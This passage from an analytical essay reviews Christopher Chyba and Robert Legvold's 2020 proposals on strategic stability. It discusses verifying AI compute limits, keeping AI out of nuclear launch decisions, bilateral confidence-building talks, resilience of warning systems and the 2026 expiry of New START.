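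The technical methods are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty still need research or are speculative, and that those available now would be of limited use for it. Some of this research is under way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws, including when it is training a model but its declared work is something else. In a real inspection, inspectors would have to do this for thousands of chips, and the owner might be trying to deceive them.

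Chyba's statement now looks too strong for the largest AI projects, because one can imagine a plausible regime for them, though nobody has built one. He still seems right about most military uses. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules that states might verify, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Software for finding mobile missiles in satellite images, for example, might need far fewer chips than their methods cover. They think chip features and network taps might let inspectors track small-scale uses of the most advanced models, but this would not help with a small model that a military had trained itself.

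Counting chips also does not show what the software will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector because their warheads differed. No equivalent measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Verification may also become harder as programmers find ways to get the same capabilities from less computing, because an agreement would have to cover ever smaller sites, which inspectors are less likely to find.

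Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) disputes Chyba's point about pace. It argues that the speed of AI research matters less than the speed at which armed forces can adopt AI, which is slow enough to leave time for agreements. It adds that some standards and testing practices for commercial AI are public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. This argument is reasonable where the danger comes from weapons in service. But a government that fears its rival's AI may react before the rival's armed forces have learned to use it, much as Chyba expects Russia or China to react to imperfect satellite tracking.

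### Keeping AI out of nuclear decisions

If states cannot limit the technology, they might still rule out particular uses. Chyba and Legvold endorse one such rule, proposed by one or more of the other *Dædalus* contributors. They accept that armed forces will use AI to interpret large amounts of data, but they say AI must not "enter or creep into actual decision-making for nuclear weapons use", intentionally or not.

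Lowther and McGiffin, the Air Force scholars who doubted that a hypersonic treaty was possible, had already proposed the opposite in 2019. They argued that Russia's gliders and stealthy underwater drones might leave Washington too little time to respond to an attack. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces. They acknowledged that it resembled the Soviet Union's reported "dead hand", a system for retaliating after an attack.

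Chyba accepts that the proposal was meant to preserve deterrence, but objects that it would place weapons capable of ending civilisation under the control of an AI. His main argument comes from Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The American system would have to react to new Russian weapons in circumstances that nobody could fully rehearse, and too quickly for people to correct a mistake. According to the theory, the usual ways of making a system more reliable may not solve this problem and can make it worse. Extra sensors and backups, for instance, would add parts that could interact in unexpected ways.

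This is a reason to expect serious errors, but it doesn't show how often they would happen. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a president with only a few minutes to decide might also make a terrible mistake. Chyba would probably start by questioning their premise, because he doubts that gliders would necessarily arrive sooner than the missiles submarines already carry. However, he makes that point about American gliders aimed at China, not Russian ones aimed at the United States.

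His other concern is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's advice instead of using one's own judgement. This applies even when a person makes the final choice. Chyba imagines a war in which AI processes far more data than any officer could check, and both sides feel they must act at "machine speed". The people in charge might feel they have no choice but to trust the system.

Chyba and Legvold would let AI interpret data but not take part in the decision. This rule is hard to apply when time is short. If a leader has ten minutes and the only usable summary of the evidence is an AI's report of an attack, that report may largely settle the decision. A strict version of the rule would also have to cover early warning, perhaps by requiring evidence that people can assess without the AI's help. Chyba and Legvold do not say where they would draw the line between interpretation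 and decision.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and included no inspections or definitions. Two years later, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

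Bessent's version covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it may require less human control, since an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends is "involved" but has little control. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Perry World House wrote the same month that governments find it relatively easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

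Checking such a commitment would be very difficult. Monitoring data centres would help little, because the software might run on a few chips inside a command network. A nuclear power would be very reluctant to open that network to foreign inspectors, who might learn how to disable it. Even if inspectors saw it once, a later software update could remove the step that requires human approval. A whistleblower or a spy might reveal the change, but a rival could not count on this because so few people would need to know. The commitment therefore fails Nitze's test, since a rival might have no clear evidence of a violation before a launch.

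A promise not to automate launch decisions could still have some value without verification. Governments could describe their launch procedures to one another in general terms, much as Chyba wanted them to exchange declarations about biology. They also have a reason to keep the promise, since a false alarm in an automated system could start a war that destroys their own country. But a government that expected an attack to kill its leaders before they could respond might accept that risk, especially if it suspected that its rival had already automated its launch decisions.

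## What does Chyba want the United States, Russia and China to do without new treaties?

In one sentence at the end of *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020), Chyba recommends "robust exchanges with potential adversaries." He doesn't say who should meet, how often, or what they should tell one another. His joint conclusion with Legvold goes further, but James Timbie, Linton Brooks and Nina Tannenwald, three other contributors to the *Dædalus* issue, provide most of the detail.

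### What the exchanges would be about

Chyba argues that a country that discovers hackers in the network that carries orders to its nuclear forces may be unable to tell what they intend, and in a crisis it may assume the worst. Chinese hackers found in the US network, for example, might be gathering intelligence or, if a conventional war were under way, trying to slow American operations. They might also be preparing to cut the president off from the missiles before a nuclear first strike.

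A ban on such intrusions would be nearly impossible to verify, and no major power is likely to give up spying. But each government could tell the others in advance which systems it considers so sensitive that any interference would look like the start of a nuclear attack. A rival that wants to avoid nuclear war would then have a reason to keep its hackers out of those systems, even if it kept spying elsewhere.

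Chyba takes a second example from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment. American early-warning satellites watch for conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. In a war in East Asia, China might attack them so that its conventional missiles could get past US defences, and Washington might think China was blinding it before a nuclear strike. Talking would help less here. China would learn how Washington might react and so understand the risk, but it would still have a military reason to attack the satellites.

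The most concrete plan for such talks is in *The End of Arms Control?* (Brooks 2020). Brooks, the chief US negotiator of the 1991 START treaty, proposes that Washington and Moscow each list the satellites on which an apparent attack might look like preparation for a first strike. They would exchange and discuss the lists every year, including what movements by other spacecraft would cause alarm. A standing group of cyber experts would meet every six months, so that its members would already know how their counterparts think when they met in a crisis.

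Brooks doubts that serving officers would speak candidly about accidental escalation, so he would use retired ones. They might discuss what would happen if the United States sent an armoured brigade to Poland or the Baltic states during a crisis. Washington would mean to reassure its allies, but Moscow could find the deployment hard to distinguish from a plan to seize Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

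He argues that neither side would have an incentive to mislead the other, since both want to avoid escalation. This seems too optimistic. A government could pad its list to protect satellites it uses for conventional warfare, and an honest list would help an enemy choose its targets if it had decided on a nuclear attack. Short lists of systems that rivals have already identified would reduce both problems. Brooks himself rates the chances of success as relatively low, and none of the Russian experts he had spoken to thought a non-traditional approach feasible. He still considers the effort worthwhile because he thinks miscalculation in a crisis is the most plausible path to nuclear war.

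### The recommendations of 2020

Chyba and Legvold end the issue with seven recommendations. They report broad but not universal agreement among the contributors on four of them:

- The United States and Russia should extend New START from 2021 to 2026 and use the time to negotiate a successor.
- If treaties prove impossible, the two should make politically binding agreements that preserve much of the benefit.
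- The United States, Russia and China should discuss their strategic concerns and which actions by a rival they would find especially dangerous.
- The three should look for common ground on restraining destabilising technologies, then make politically binding agreements while recognising the limits of verification.

The remaining three are ideas from one or a few contributors that Chyba and Legvold endorse. One is the rule against AI in nuclear decisions. Another is that the United States should make its warning, command and communications systems more resilient, so that they keep working under attack. The third is that supporters of deterrence and of disarmament should stop treating their aims as opposed, since limits on weapons numbers or on destabilising technologies could serve both.

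Chyba prefers political agreements because of the obstacles to treaties in 2020. The US Senate seemed unwilling to ratify almost any treaty. Russia wanted the next treaty to cover missile defence, precision conventional weapons and other countries' forces. The United States was unlikely to accept treaty limits on missile defence, and China was unlikely to join any formal process. A political agreement avoids only the obstacle of Senate ratification, because the governments would still have to agree on what to limit.

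### Timbie's package and Tannenwald's regime

Timbie (2020), in *A Way Forward*, tries to settle it by including everyone's concerns. He spent decades at the State Department working on nuclear negotiations, and he thinks blundering into nuclear war is now more likely than a deliberate large-scale attack. His political commitments would mostly last ten years, with a review after five. The United States and Russia would stay within New START's limits until 2025 and then go about 20 per cent lower. They would exchange data and visit one another's sites, though he accepts that this could not replicate the treaty's intrusive verification. Several of his other measures deal with misunderstandings of the kind that worry Chyba:

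| Danger | Timbie's proposal |
|---|---|
| A spacecraft approaches a warning satellite and causes alarm | Agree on a minimum distance, and set up a channel for consultation |
| A faulty sensor reports an attack | Show one another live data from early-warning systems |
| A government mistakes cyber espionage for preparation for an attack | Hold joint exercises on how cyber and conventional operations interact |
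| A country mistakes a conventional hypersonic missile for a nuclear one | Put no nuclear warheads on hypersonic weapons, except those that intercontinental missiles carry |

Chyba cites Timbie's essay when he writes that states could in principle overcome the obstacles to limiting hypersonic weapons. Timbie's proposal would let every country keep conventional versions. If all complied, a government that detected a glider could usually assume it was not nuclear, unless an intercontinental missile had launched it. Wilkening's worry would remain, because the government still wouldn't know whether the glider was heading for its nuclear forces.

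One of his bargains has become harder to strike since 2020. He suggested that Washington and Moscow promise not to test or deploy missile-defence interceptors in space for ten years, which might persuade Russia to accept limits on its offensive weapons. Neither country had such interceptors at the time. The United States is now developing them, so it would have to give up an existing programme.

In *Life beyond Arms Control*, Tannenwald (2020), a political scientist at Brown University, looks for steps that states can take with little or no negotiation, whereas Timbie designs a negotiated package. Tannenwald calls for a "global regime of nuclear restraint and responsibility", built from reciprocal promises and unilateral measures. Her twelve steps include promises not to use nuclear weapons first, more openness about stockpiles and doctrine, and cuts by Congress to new weapons it considers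 unnecessary. She also thinks the United States need not match Russia weapon for weapon, and cites the analyst Vince Manzo, who argued that Washington could meet its deterrence goals within New START's limits even if Russia exceeded them by hundreds of warheads.

Restraint of this kind has worked on a large scale before. In 1991 Washington and Moscow made parallel promises under which, Tannenwald writes, they withdrew about 17,000 tactical nuclear weapons without a treaty or verification. Timbie is more cautious. He calls Moscow's implementation "problematic" and would want data exchanges and visits if the two countries made such promises again.

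Chyba and Legvold concede that Timbie's agreements would be more fragile than treaties, easier for a new president to repudiate and harder to verify. They are unsure how realistic his proposals are, given Russia's demands, but think governments should explore them vigorously. They see a challenge in making the unilateral measures in Tannenwald's plan effective beyond the United States, France and the United Kingdom. She relies heavily on public pressure to move governments, which she accepts will be felt most in democracies in the near future.

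### Resilience

A government can protect its own warning systems without a rival's cooperation. Chyba uses the example of a 2015 Pentagon paper on threats to American satellites. The paper listed options such as defending the satellites, quickly launching replacements, and spreading their work across several spacecraft, and it assessed how well these would help US forces carry on fighting. Chyba wants each option to be judged also by how much it would contribute to strategic stability.

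Qu
ick replacement does poorly on this test. A strategic missile attack on the United States would take about thirty minutes. If several warning satellites failed during a crisis and replacements arrived a few hours later, American leaders would have less information when they most feared an attack. The ability to replace satellites might discourage an enemy from attacking them, but it would not reassure a president who had just lost some. Chyba therefore prefers measures that keep warning available throughout, such as using more satellites of different kinds, protecting them physically and deceiving an attacker about where they are.

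Timbie also proposes backup systems on the ground, and recommends that societies prepare for cyberattacks as Estonia did after 2007, when attacks disrupted its government, banks and media for several weeks. Such resilience might also make a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack less tempting. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review raised the possibility of using nuclear threats to deter catastrophic cyberattacks. Timbie thinks it is imprudent to plan on starting a nuclear war in response to a non-nuclear attack, and would instead spend more on defence and non-nuclear responses.

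Chyba considers better disease surveillance purely stabilising, because it would make a biological attack less effective and threatens nobody. He is warier of "active" cyber defence, because an adversary might interpret some forms of it as escalation.

### What happened to New START

Most of the *Dædalus* contributors feared that Washington and Moscow would not extend New START, but the two governments extended it for five years in early 2021. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, described the reaction as "a collective sigh of relief". The contributors were right that a successor treaty was unlikely.

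Timbie, Tannenwald and Brooks had all wanted leaders to reaffirm Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom did so in January 2022. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and repeatedly made nuclear threats during the war. In February 2023, it suspended its participation in New START but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

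In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. This was a minimal version of the political agreement that Chyba and Legvold had recommended, because it kept the numerical limits but did not include inspections. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Donald Trump at first called the proposal a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump said he wanted a better one, and his officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's build-up. China's disarmament ambassador refused to join negotiations at that stage, saying that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

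Some restraint continued after the treaty ended, at least for a time. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Axios had reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed a six-month understanding, but the US official Christopher Yeaw said "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

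Lavrov's promise resembles the reciprocal restraint Tannenwald proposed, but without the verification she wanted the two sides to keep. This matters because a country can increase its deployed forces by putting more warheads on missiles it already has. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. Brooks warned in 2020 that New START supplied some information the United States could not get any other way. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told the Senate in February 2026 that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States if Washington started to expand its forces.

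The three-way discussions that Chyba and Legvold recommended had made little progress by then. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss nuclear weapons, but Liang reports that they did not sustain the dialogue. In February 2026 Yeaw said that the United States had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. One possible venue was an existing forum for the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose experts had met in Cairo in December 2025. By November 2026 nuclear limits were on the agenda for the American, Russian and Chinese leaders.

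### What Chyba added after the invasion of Ukraine

Three months before New START expired, Chyba (2025) wrote in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* that a one-year extension of its limits was possible. He was more worried about what might follow if the United States, Russia and China each decided to match the combined arsenals of the other two. If each had 1,000 warheads, each would want 2,000, and once all had 2,000, each would want 4,000. He saw "purposeful restraint or diplomatic agreement" as the only ways out of such a race.

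Much of the article concerns how badly governments can misread each other. American intelligence correctly concluded that Russia would invade Ukraine, but senior French and German officials thought the consequences would deter Moscow. Chyba attributes some of the mistakes to a lack of "strategic empathy", meaning that analysts treated reasoning that differed from their own as irrational. He contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy's advisers included Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who spoke Russian and had worked closely with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy's defence secretary later called Thompson's advice critical to the outcome.

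Chyba expects the United States to find China harder to understand than Russia, because it has far less experience discussing nuclear weapons with China. He wants universities and the government to fund language and regional studies, and agencies to hire experts in these fields and respect their advice. The exchanges he recommended in 2020 to warn rivals about dangerous acts could also train people to interpret what those rivals do.

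Chyba's own account suggests that such expertise may achieve little. Putin published his views on Ukraine in 2021, but they did not show what losses he would accept to act on them. Chyba describes all three major powers as having "personalist governments of varying degrees", in which much depends on one leader. Brooks's cyber experts might come to understand each other very well and still be unable to predict what their leaders would do or get them to listen.

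The war also casts doubt on the value of political promises. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom committed to respect Ukraine's borders. The only response to a violation that the document specified was to seek action from the UN Security Council, where all three have a veto. Chyba writes that Moscow "simply swept its 1994 commitments aside". A promise to stay under a warhead limit is somewhat safer, because each side can respond to cheating by building more weapons of its own. But it has to discover the cheating first, and Lavrov's promise provides no new way to do that.

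### Should the United States rely on strength instead?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that nuclear superiority helps a state prevail in crises. If he is right, Washington has reason to rely less on dialogue and arms control and more on American strength, and it should be slow to give up a technology in which it leads. Chyba and Legvold cite his work alongside a contrary book by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, but they don't try to settle the dispute.

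In 2020 Chyba acknowledged that some supporters of a new technology may knowingly prefer an advantage to stability in the near term, but he argued that they must still understand and weigh the technology's effects on stability. For example, satellites that could track mobile missiles might push Russia towards launching on warning, which would endanger Americans too. Such hidden risks may not always outweigh the benefits, so someone who accepts Kroenig's argument could weigh them as Chyba asks and still choose the advantage.

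Chyba's 2025 article offers some evidence against overemphasizing the number of nuclear weapons. Russia has far more tactical nuclear weapons than NATO but has not openly attacked the alliance, even though NATO members supply Ukraine with arms and intelligence. Chyba suggests that deterrence may depend more on the durability of American commitments to allies than on the details of nuclear forces. He admits that Russia may have held back partly because its army was busy in Ukraine.

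Brad Roberts, who directed policy for the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review, has a different objection. Chyba and Legvold summarise him as arguing that Russia is no longer a potential partner in reducing nuclear risks. *On Adapting Nuclear Deterrence to Reduce Nuclear Risk* (Roberts 2020) cites Russian violations of several agreements, and Roberts sees no immediate prospect that Russia or China will join in remaking deterrence. He still supports dialogue among the five recognised nuclear powers and renewing arms control for new purposes, but he expects few results soon.

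Chyba judges proposals mainly by whether they would reduce the overall risk once their side effects are included. He therefore defends the Obama administration's rejection of a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Tannenwald wants such a promise, but Chyba argues that it might encourage an attack with non-nuclear weapons on an American ally. He also defends the administration's refusal to take more missiles off alert, because in a crisis both sides might rush to put them back on alert, and each might conclude that the other was about to attack.

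The case for talking to Russia holds even if it is not a partner, because arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense is meant for potential enemies. Rivals who distrust each other are most likely to misread a cyber intrusion, but their distrust also makes them less willing to talk. In *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Perkovich argues that pursuing restraint can improve relations, in reply to an old joke that arms control is possible only when relations are too good to need it.

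Researchers have continued to propose smaller steps. Peczeli (2024) argues that governments can adapt existing tools, including political commitments and confidence-building measures, to emerging technologies. Acton et al., at the Carnegie Endowment, set out to restart US-Russian work on reducing risks and involve China. Some steps would require very little trust. In 2020, Tannenwald proposed that the United States and China notify each other before launching long-range missiles. The United States and Russia have had such an agreement since 1988, and Russia and China since 2009.
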